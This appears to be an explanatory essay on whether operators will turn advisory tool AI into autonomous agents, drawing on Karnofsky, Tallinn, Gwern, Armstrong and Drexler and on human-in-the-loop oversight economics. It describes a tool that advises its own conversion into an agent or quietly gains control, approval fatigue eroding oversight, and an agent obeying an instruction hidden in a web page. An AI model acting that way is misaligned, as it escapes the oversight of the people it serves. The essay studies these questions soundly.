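# Whether operators will turn tool AI into general agents

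## What it means to turn a tool into an agent

A route planner such as Google Maps compares the routes between two places and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car makes much the same comparison and then drives. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) call the route planner a tool AI, meaning a system that calculates and reports while a person decides and acts. The car is an agent AI because it carries out the actions it selects without a person approving each one.

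Some of those writers have proposed that people should build very capable AI only as a tool, so that a person has to choose each action. An objection nearly as old as the proposal is that this would not protect anyone for long, because the people who run such tools will let them act alone wherever that benefits them, and so tools inevitably become agents. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "agent" and "inevitably" mean, since people use each word in several ways.

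### Report or execute

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, and a reader reposted the part about tools as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first step, both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, such as speed of arrival, given a set of data D. In the second, a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its probable results and other actions that scored well, while an agent's instruction is "Execute Action A."

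Karnofsky had sketched the tool as code a year earlier, in emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication. In simplified form it runs like this:

```
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict what the action would lead to
    score = rate the outcome against the goal
    keep the action if its score is the best so far
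report the best action
```

Changing "report" to "execute" in the last line turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step would have to outperform existing people and computers. If so, whoever has built a very capable tool has already done most of the work of building the agent. Tallinn suggested in the same emails that a short "main loop" around the predictor would supply the rest.

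Karnofsky drew a more comforting lesson from the same structure. He believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it and have the program stop after reporting its results. His example was Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* On the show it ran in what he called "agent mode" and spoke its answers, but its operators could instead have had it list the candidate answers with their scores. The same separation also makes it possible for a less careful programmer to add back the step that a careful one left out.

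The single changed line also leaves out some work, since a program needs a car it can steer before it can execute a route. Karnofsky remarked in 2011 that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooked the car up to it, something "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." He was right that it was not easy, but the idea did tempt companies, some of which now run driverless taxis. When the action is text, such as an email, a share order or a computer command, letting the program carry it out may take only a few lines of code.

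Replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the best plan for an ambitious goal will rarely look like a road on a map. It will look more like "implement this algorithm, fund that research lab", and the person choosing among such plans depends entirely on the tool's summary of them. Armstrong thought that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. If users can't understand the tool's reports, they are only nominally making the decision.

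Definitions of tool AI often mention goals as well. The forum LessWrong, where much of the early argument took place, contrasts a tool with "an agent with its own action and goal-seeking behavior", and Karnofsky too stressed that Google Maps does not want anything. But acting and wanting are separate, and only acting is easy to observe. A thermostat can act without approval whether or not it wants a warm room. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also avoids defining agency by wants. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and intentions, which AI systems are not known to have, so the paper instead measures how much control people give up.

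### Who approves, and what they approve

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a system, and the maker is the company or laboratory that builds and supplies it. A conversion is any change that turns a system that advises a person into one that acts without that person's approval. Either the operator or the maker can carry one out. An operator might switch off a confirmation prompt, or write a script that passes the tool's answers straight to another machine. A maker might sell a version without the prompt.

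Military writers have the most settled vocabulary for how much human approval a system needs. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the terms this way for weapons, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) applies them to automated processes in general. A driver who follows a map is in the loop, a driver who rests both hands while the car steers is on it, and a passenger in a driverless taxi is out of it.

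The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the American military's categories: semi-autonomous weapons (in), human-supervised autonomous weapons (on) and autonomous weapons (out). According to the primer, the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The Department of Defense directive that sets the categories, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an American official who calls a weapon autonomous may mean one that a soldier is watching and can stop.

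The operator's role decides the category, so the same machine can move between categories without new engineering. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can fly a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop and holds back a capacity the drone already has.

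The opposite can also happen without any change to the software. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours autonomous weapons and whom Human Rights Watch quotes, agrees that an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp" provides no effective oversight. This makes conversion hard to measure, because a log can record each approval but not whether the operator read anything first.

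An operator's approval also has to be for something specific. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone or missile onto a target over the last stretch of flight. The Department of Defense classes a weapon with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous so long as an operator chose the target, even though nobody steers the final dive. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security gives a case that is hard to judge under this rule. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers what they do.

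### Three changes under one word

When people say that a tool has become an agent, they may mean that it now acts without approval, that it works through long tasks, or that it can do many kinds of task. Mitchell and colleagues found companies using "agent" for everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that take many steps. They adapted a scale with five levels to distinguish such systems. On the lowest level, a program prints what a language model produces. On the second, the model's output determines which branch of the program runs, and on the third, it determines which function runs and with what inputs. On the fourth, a "multi-step agent" determines whether to continue and what to do next, and people control only which functions exist. On the highest level, the system writes new code and runs it.

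The ladder measures how much of the program's course the model decides. It doesn't measure whether a person approves each step, so a multi-step loop would fit the fourth level whether or not it pauses for permission. It also leaves out range, which Mitchell and colleagues list separately under "versatility", a category that includes how many domains and types of task a system can handle. Keeping approval, length and range on three separate scales makes familiar systems easier to compare.

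| System | Approval of each action | Length of a task | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None; a person sets the temperature (out of the loop) | One switch on or off, repeated indefinitely | One |
| Aircraft autopilot | None, but pilots watch and can take over (on the loop) | Minutes to hours on a set course | A few, all of them flying |
| Loitering munition (a weapon that waits over an area and dives on a target) | Varies by model and by army, from in to out of the loop | One flight | One: find a target and strike it |
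| Chatbot without access to other software | The user decides what to do with each answer (in the loop) | One reply | Very wide, but only as advice |
| Coding agent | Depends on the setting: each command, or none under auto-approve | Many steps | Wide: most things a computer can do by running code |

A thermostat runs unattended but does only one job. People have trusted simple regulators like this for a very long time; Mitchell and colleagues mention a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built around 250 BCE, which kept its own flow constant. None of those devices has become more general. A chatbot is the opposite case, since it covers most subjects that people write about but has no effect until its user acts on what it wrote.

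Loitering munitions differ widely in how much human approval they need. Just Security reports that the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and that Ukrainian intelligence credits Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, with choosing its own targets. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 had a human pilot until the final dive. All of these weapons have at most narrow autonomy, meaning they can act without approval within one fixed task. A general agent would also need to score high on the range scale, because it can pursue many kinds of goals across many domains. Of the five systems in the table, only the coding agent both acts and comes close to that range.

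As tasks grow longer, one approval at the start covers more actions that nobody looked at, even if the operator never changes a setting. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent for help writing a conference paper. The agent looks up well-cited papers, gathers material from the internet and drafts an outline, but the user approved only the original request.

### Four readings of "inevitably"

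The word "inevitably" is just as loose. At least four claims travel under it, each bolder than the one before:

- Some operator will convert some tool (the existence claim).
- Most operators will convert their tools where that pays (the majority claim).
- Competition will force all operators to convert, including those who would rather not (the compulsion claim).
- What comes out of all this will be a general agent (the generality claim).

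A single case is enough to prove the existence claim. For modest tools the claim is hardly disputed, since Watson on *Jeopardy!* would count as a case, but for very powerful systems it is more open to dispute. One commenter under Karnofsky's reposted text was sure that some group or individual would eventually build an agent, because people always give in to curiosity. Another asked why, in that case, nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed for maximum fallout. The second commenter granted that such bombs require vast infrastructure and political will, while an agent should require only know-how once computers are powerful enough.

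Testing the majority claim requires a count of the operators who could have converted and did not. It also requires a measure of "pays" that does not depend on what they chose. Otherwise, whenever operators keep a human in the loop, as the users of the Altius do, one could say that conversion did not pay for them, and no evidence could count against the claim. Possible measures include speed, wages, losses and the cost of accidents.

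The compulsion claim gains support if firms or armies that keep people in the loop fail or abandon the practice, and loses support if they go on competing for years. Even Gwern, who wrote the best-known essay on the side of conversion, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, does not quite make this claim. Gwern expects agents to win out unless they are considerably worse than tools, but allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption, even though the pressure to adopt them remains.

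The generality claim concerns range, while the other three concern approval. It could therefore come true through one laboratory while most operators kept their tools as tools, or prove false in a world full of unattended thermostats and missiles. The drone test, which a commenter proposed in June 2012 under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, therefore bears much more on the other claims than on this one. The existence and generality claims together are enough to concern anyone worried about a single catastrophic system. The majority and compulsion claims matter more to people who want to know how much of ordinary work, or of war, will still involve people.

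Gwern holds that operators will inevitably turn tools into agents, perhaps after some delay, because people want results and value advice only as a means to them. Karnofsky held that tools are the natural default, since nearly all software already works that way. Mitchell and colleagues see the industry moving towards autonomy but think developers can still refuse the last step, which is to build systems that write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

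## The argument that operators will remove the human whenever it pays

In an email to Karnofsky on 13 May 2011, Tallinn argued that a very capable predictor would have an "inherent instability" even if it only reported its results. Someone could connect it, on purpose or through a bug, to a trivial "master" program that acts on those results. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

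### A short loop around a harmless predictor

Here is the master program in simplified form, with one extra line that keeps a person involved:

```
goal = a number to raise or lower
repeat forever:
    data = measure the current state of the world
    plan = ask the predictor which action would best serve the goal
    wait for a person to approve the plan
    carry out the plan
```

Suppose a shop owner runs this loop with profit as the goal. On each pass, the program reads the latest sales, uses the predictor to find the price change that would raise profit most, waits for the owner to agree, and changes the price. The next pass starts from the new sales figures, so the program can correct a bad guess without anyone pointing it out. As long as the program waits for approval, it is a tool that runs in a loop. If the owner deletes the line of code that makes it wait, it becomes an agent that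 can set prices all night without the owner. The predictor is the same in both cases, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the change.

Tallinn's master program had no step where it waited for a person to decide. On 25 May he suggested that owners would not want one, because if several groups ran such systems in competition, each would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make its own the most powerful, partly by cutting the time it spent waiting for a person.

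Karnofsky conceded much of this the next day. He thought adding the loop was probably trivial, though a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He also agreed that operators would face pressure to remove the human, but doubted it mattered. He considered a long race between reckless owners very unlikely, because the first to have such a system could use its advice to develop superweapons and stop everyone else. He also thought even a greedy owner would be afraid to let the system act alone.

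The existence claim needs only one owner or one bug, so the ease of writing the loop supports it. Tallinn's point about rivals supports the compulsion claim only if the race lasts long enough for idle time to decide the winner. Neither point shows that the resulting agent would be general. A loop around a price predictor can only set prices, and Tallinn got a general agent because he and Karnofsky had assumed a general predictor.

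### What waiting for a person costs

Gwern put a figure on idle time with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the time that the human initially takes, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so h is 0.5. If the machine's half becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Further improvements to the machine can make the process at most twice as fast as it was originally. If the human takes nine-tenths of the time, the process can become at most 1.11 times faster.

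| Human's share of the time at the start (h) | Speed-up of the machine's part (s) | Overall speed-up with the human | Overall speed-up without the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.98 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1.11 | 1,000 |

The gain from removing the person grows as the machine improves. With h at 0.5, removal makes the process 11 times faster when s is 10, and 101 times faster when s is 100. An operator who has good reason to keep a person may therefore lose that reason when the machine improves. Gwern adds that the gain may justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

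However, Amdahl's law measures only time and treats the person's step as pure delay. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work with AI agents, but defines the human's share as the part of a task that is new enough to need human judgement, so removing the person would leave that part undone. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's, under which people with faster machines can do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. An operator can profit in this way and still keep the person, although each approval then has to cover more of the machine's work.

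The argument also depends on speed being valuable. High-frequency trading is the standard example because a trader who arrives second may get nothing. Someone choosing a mortgage, however, gains very little from getting an answer ten seconds sooner. So Amdahl's law supports the majority claim in work where speed earns money, and supports the compulsion claim only where slower competitors go out of business.

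Gwern's economic argument rests on speed and on people's preference for results over advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about AI laboratories, saying they are trying to build agents because it makes business sense, their users want them and their investors are excited.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy might gain from AI that replaces people. Sytsma compared a "Tool World", where AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and owners can make as many copies as their computers will run. Sytsma ran a model of economic growth from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year,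 with a median difference of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, all of them with inefficient agents and too little computing power.

Sytsma calls the overall result unsurprising, because the model ties growth to the size of the human population in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that the agents are already safe. Its figures are best read as an upper bound on the temptation to remove the human. They describe the gain to a whole economy, whereas an operator weighs only its own gains and losses.

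### Whether acting also makes a system smarter

Gwern's essay also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to give advice, in which case it performs exactly as a tool would, and it can act when acting would do better. Because an agent has all of a tool's options and more, its best option can't be worse than the tool's.

But the proof is about the best choice, and a real agent may choose badly. Gwern grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses. Operators may not want to accept those losses. If a bank's agent makes a bad payment, it doesn't help the bank that the agent could have left the money where it was. The proof therefore gives operators a reason to want a well-behaved agent, but by itself it doesn't establish any of the four claims about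 what they will do.

Gwern considers another claim more important: systems that act will also become better at thinking. A program that studies a fixed set of data can learn only what is in it. In Gwern's example, a data set of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the data could not learn to grip. A program that controls the arm can try something, keep whatever worked best and vary it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached a professional level by learning from records of human games, then became better than any human by playing against itself.

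But AlphaGo played those games inside a computer, and nobody had to give up control over anything outside it. Much of what Gwern counts as action is of this kind, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves mathematically that a language model with a tool such as a code interpreter can produce results that it could not produce with text alone. It adds that even where text alone would do in theory, writing out a complex algorithm step by step may take more text than is practical. A model can run code in a sealed-off computer and still leave every decision about the outside world to its user. A maker can therefore train a system by letting it act and then sell it as a tool.

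The main objection to the learning claim is that language models get most of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed body of text, which involves no action. On this view, reinforcement learning, which rewards a system's successful attempts so that it makes more like them, adds only a little. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning since 2024 to train "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, and researchers have tried to find out what it adds.

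Their usual test is to give the original model many tries at each problem and see whether it catches up with the trained one. It often does in the studies that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before the training but right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 tries. This might happen because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, the training can only reward correct answers that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from problems it always fails.

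There is also some evidence of new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a modest but real improvement in reasoning when training went on long enough. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents on knowledge tasks, reports that its trained model scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, and solved some problems that the original failed all sixteen times. The original might have caught up with more attempts, since the small model sometimes needed more than sixteen to solve school mathematics.

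On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but supports the economic argument. A system that acts alone usually gets one try, so it needs this reliability more than a tool that gives a person 64 suggestions to choose from. The training therefore makes unattended use more attractive. It also lends some support to the generality claim, because developers apply it to models with a very wide range of abilities. It doesn't settle whether the operator will then stop approving actions.

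### When approval is worth its price

Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of mistakes. A simple rule can include it. The rule is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. It says that an operator will drop approval when

cost of reviewing one action > error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss the operator bears from an error

The right-hand side is the amount an average review saves. Suppose a review costs 2 dollars, the system makes an error in 1% of its actions, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error costs the operator 300 dollars. The average review then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.50 dollars, which is less than it costs, so the operator drops it. If each error costs 10,000 dollars, the average review saves 50 dollars and the operator keeps it. Review breaks even when an error costs 400 dollars.

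The same company could therefore let an agent issue small refunds while a person still approves its large payments. The rule supplies the independent measure of "pays" that the majority claim needs. It also counts against the compulsion claim, because an operator with costly errors saves money by keeping the reviewer. But as systems improve, fewer tasks justify a review. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.03%, reviewing a task where an error would cost 10,000 dollars saves only 1.50 dollars on average, which is no longer enough to justify the review.

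Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) developed a fuller version in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, in which an employee can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In their model too, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate, the chance of catching an error and the value of correcting it together outweigh the effort. They found that a small difference in how well two employees spot errors can change behaviour abruptly, so that one checks the AI's work and the other passes it on unread, though neither is lazy or mistaken about the odds. Similarly, a firm could stop checking after a small improvement in its software.

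People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with the output when checking was easier or when the consequences were more obvious. But according to the paper, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about AI suggestions also hold for actions that an AI takes by itself.

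Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had appealed to the same trade-off in his June 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the user first. People rarely think of such software because they never deal with it directly. Yudkowsky argued that software works this way because human advice usually costs too much or adds too little.

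His examples support the majority claim for small, fast, repetitive actions, where one error does little harm and a review would take far longer than the action. They don't support the generality claim, since a fuel controller does only one task. They also aren't quite cases of conversion, because engineers designed most of these systems to act from the start.

The share of errors that a reviewer catches can also change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely, and that people who hand over a task for long enough lose the skill they would need to judge it. Under the rule above, a reviewer who catches 1% of the 10,000-dollar errors instead of half saves only 1 dollar per review. It then makes sense to drop the review, although a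 rested and practised reviewer would still have been worth paying for.

An operator who stops asking a person to approve trivial actions may get better judgement on serious ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a program that gives each proposed action a risk score and consults a person only when the score is above a threshold. Each request tires the reviewer, so the best threshold depends on how many requests the reviewer has already handled.

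Repeated errors are another reason to keep some reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) imagines a factory's purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival supplier. The agent places forty orders with the first supplier at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. The book adds this effect to a formula for the cheapest amount of review. If errors don't repeat, the operator should check either everything or nothing, but if they do, the cheapest policy can be to check only some actions. In one example, where the expected harm from an unchecked action is about a third of the cost of checking it, the operator should check roughly a fifth of all actions. According to the book, nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system.

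Suppose an error still costs 10,000 dollars, but customers or strangers, rather than the operator, bear 97% of it. The operator's share is 300 dollars, the same as in the cheap case, so it drops the review. Each skipped review saves the operator 2 dollars but adds expected losses of 1.50 dollars for the operator and 48.50 dollars for everyone else. With these figures, an operator who bears less than 4% of the loss will drop the review. Huang and colleagues find a similar conflict inside organisations, where an employee may gain from handing work to an AI without checking the result, while the employer loses.

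Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen across the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the human time needed to check it limits how far the cost of checking can fall. They add that automation removes the junior jobs in which people learned to check. They call the present arrangement, with humans in the loop, "dynamically unstable", because using unchecked agents becomes rational for each firm while others carry much of the risk. Yet they say the outcome is "not inevitable", and one of their remedies is to make firms liable for the harm. In the example above, full liability would bring the operator's loss back to 10,000 dollars, and the review would again be worth 50 dollars to the operator.

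### Why "someone will" is easier to defend than "everyone will"

Gwern also makes a claim that needs no average operator at all. People differ in what they want, so "some will inevitably choose to use agents." The arithmetic behind this is simple. If n operators each have a chance p of converting their tool, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

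With p at 1% and n at 500, the chance that nobody converts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one operator converts is therefore about 99.3%, even though each is very likely to refuse. On average, only five of the 500 convert, far short of a majority.

The same arithmetic counts against the claim that every operator will convert. If each of the 500 operators has a 99% chance of converting, the chance that all of them do is again 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. To defend the compulsion claim, one must show that competitors will drive the operators that don't convert out of business, but the break-even rule suggests that some of those operators will be better off as they are.

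The 99.3% figure assumes that the operators choose independently and that there are 500 of them. If all 500 rent the same model from one maker, and the maker decides whether it can act unattended, their choices will be correlated. In the extreme case where they all do the same thing, the chance that any of them converts the model is only 1%. The number of operators also matters. If only five organisations in the world could run a certain system, the chance that at least one converts it falls to about 5%. It is therefore close to certain that someone will convert a cheap tool that many people own, but much less so for a system that only a few laboratories or governments can afford. Those few may also face stronger temptations that raise each one's chance of converting the system far above 1%, and the formula can't be used to estimate that chance.

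### A tool whose best advice is to convert it

Apart from Tallinn's remark about bugs, all of these arguments begin with a person who wants an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong proposed one that does not. A user might ask a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the user's money, energy and influence. The tool is also one of the user's resources, and it may be more capable than any employee. Armstrong argued that, for almost any goal, the best plan would then be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." This plan becomes better as the tool becomes more capable.

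The plan does not have to be explicit about this. It might be a long list of sensible-looking steps that together give the tool control of something, or it might lead the tool's users to consult it constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong's title refers to wanting, but the argument depends only on a search for good plans that includes the tool among the available means.

One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do one thing and then stop would not turn itself into an agent. Armstrong replied that the tool may suggest a plan and stop, but the plan may still be to make the tool an agent. The commenter answered that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true of a program that searches only roads, but Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that can search almost any kind of plan. He admitted in the same discussion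 that he had a toy example and did not yet know how far it extended to real systems.

The argument supports the existence claim but doesn't prove it, because a person still has to accept the plan. It bears more directly on the generality claim, because a tool with that much range would become an agent with the same range. Another commenter raised a more ordinary worry, asking how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

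## The argument that software stays a tool unless people choose otherwise

Karnofsky thought that somebody has to decide to let a program act, and that people usually make this decision with care, so he did not expect them to drift into building agents one good idea at a time. He gave his reasons most fully on 22 June 2011, near the end of the emails he and Tallinn published. Nearly all software up to then, he wrote, helped people by offering predictions and suggestions, and let them examine the reasons. Programmers found such software easy to write, and he thought it was both more useful and safer than software that acted. He therefore took the tool as the default for very capable AI as well, and thought that anyone who expected an agent should explain why.

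### Why an owner would keep the tool a tool

His example was Google Maps, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect to a car. A driver enters a destination, looks at the route, and can then rule out a road or change the destination and request a new route.

In a phone call with Tallinn in May 2011, Karnofsky predicted that in any given field, a team of people and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. If he was right, the best system available would include a person for a while, and an operator who removed that person would get worse results. He thought such teams might achieve so much during this period, perhaps including superweapons or new ways of thinking about AI design, that earlier work on the safety of agents would hardly matter.

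In the June email, Karnofsky made the claim most relevant to operators, that people connect software to something that acts only once they are very confident that doing so is safe. A year later, in the text that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described this caution as conventional wisdom. He allowed that a programmer might ignore it and release an agent to gain power, but he attributed that to "shortsighted greed" and proposed security measures to stop such people from launching unsafe agents.

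He also argued that even a greedy owner would do better with a tool. On 26 May 2011 he described what he would do if he owned the first very capable predictor and had no scruples. He would ask it for a plan to take over the world. If the plan was too slow or too uncertain, he might have the program revise its prediction method and calculate again until it had a plan worth showing him. The program could repeat this many times without him, but it would always finish by displaying a plan. Letting the system change itself beyond recognition and act in the world would be "the last thing I'd want to do", especially if he knew the arguments about the danger. He also wouldn't trust research meant to make such a system safe. In a later email he guessed that he would have at least a week's lead over his rivals and that this would be plenty, so he wouldn't need to save the minutes a person spends reading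 a plan.

This is a good answer to Tallinn's worry about a race if one owner really is that far ahead. It applies much less well to a shop, a bank or an army whose rivals run similar software, because none of them can win everything with one plan and each has to renew any advantage every day.

Critics also disputed the premise that software mostly advises. Besides his examples of code that acts without asking, Yudkowsky mentioned theorem-proving programs in which a person suggests a route to the proof and the program follows it, reversing the usual roles. A commenter under Karnofsky's reposted text cited scripts that check on servers and send emails, and a robot that cleaned the living room. The commenter saw no reason why people would want agents any less once tools became more capable. Both sides had a point, since most programs that people consult only give advice, but a great deal of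 other code acts without anyone consulting it. Finding out how often operators let a working advisory program act on its own would require following the same systems over time.

On 24 June Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a belief, with more than 99% probability, that three things would all be true barring disaster: the first very capable general AI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

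Only Tallinn's last condition concerns what people do with a finished tool, so his 1% is not an estimate of how many operators will choose not to turn their tools into agents. Karnofsky said the same day that he and Tallinn seemed to disagree less about programming than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would probably use such an AI.

One passage in *Objection 2* brings Karnofsky closer to his critics. He suggested that a tool that needs more data to score its options well should begin by proposing how to collect the data and letting a person decide. Once a particular step had clearly worked as intended, the programmers could let the system skip human review of that step. Programmers who kept doing this would gradually turn the tool into a system that collects its own data without asking anyone, but they would have evidence before removing each review. Tallinn and Gwern expected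 competition to push operators towards autonomy whether or not they had such evidence.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to lead the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had begun to fund work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, posted on 6 September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once wondered why so few experts worried about AI with the wrong goals. He had guessed that they had good reasons, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one, but he no longer thought so. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer document he wrote, gives more detail.

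Part of the change concerned engineering. Reinforcement learning gave him the impression that developers might need much less time and effort to build a capable agent than a capable tool, a possibility he had recognised before but thought unlikely. He had also guessed that programmers could generally make an AI's reasoning visible, but reinforcement learning and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) seemed to make that extremely hard.

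In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI, and Karnofsky paid attention to how AI researchers received it. He saw none of them make an argument like his own about tools. This made him think the distinction between tools and agents was less likely to be important, and especially less likely to explain the experts' lack of interest. He wrote that the tool approach might still have potential, but that he saw a greater risk of it proving infeasible.

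So Karnofsky had changed his mind about how developers would build capable AI and about what experts believed. He did not write that operators had turned out to be careless, or that they gained by removing the human. The engineering points still affect operators indirectly. If agents are easier to build, a product may arrive ready to act, and an operator who wants a tool has to restrict it. And if a system can't display its reasoning, the person who reviews its plans will probably catch fewer errors, so each review is less useful.

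### Many bounded services in place of one agent

A later version of the argument also covers software that does more than give advice. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a large collection of AI services could provide whatever people wanted from a general agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time." Translation is a typical example. A very good translation program may need a lot of knowledge about history, engineering and science, but its job ends once it has translated the text.

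A collection of such programs can be general because making a new program is also a task. At present, researchers choose a problem, define a range of possible solutions, state an objective and use an optimisation method to find a system that meets it. As AI takes over these steps, some services will be able to build others on request. When somebody brings a task that no existing service can do, a development service trains a new system or combines several old ones. The collection can then do any task, although none of its members can. It also improves as the development services do, without any program having to rewrite itself.

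Drexler applied this to medical research. Curing cancer involves many different jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling cells, choosing between proposals and treating patients. Different systems could do these jobs, and laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of many of them. Other writers had used the goal of curing cancer to show how a single powerful agent might go wrong, for instance by kidnapping people for its experiments, but Drexler saw no clear technical advantage in giving the whole task to one agent. More generally, he thought that companies and armies compete for particular results, and that this competition does not in itself require a system with open-ended goals.

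Drexler's AI services may still act without approval. He expected competition to push people into handing over "tactical" decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where a slow response can mean losing. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and mistakes in them do more harm. Drexler reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, which a busy leader could quickly choose from. A strategy can also include instant responses that people planned in advance, as American nuclear strategy does. He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

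Even so, Drexler thought general agents would probably appear "unless actively prevented". Scientific curiosity and a long-standing ambition would encourage people to try to build one, and services that could build almost any AI system would make it easier. He saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. He was particularly concerned that people might build highly adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. A group of connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He was reassured that people would have very capable services for advice and security before general agents appeared, and could use them to contain a dangerous one.

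Drexler comes close to accepting both the existence claim and the generality claim, but he disagrees that competition will force everyone to hand their larger decisions to a general agent.

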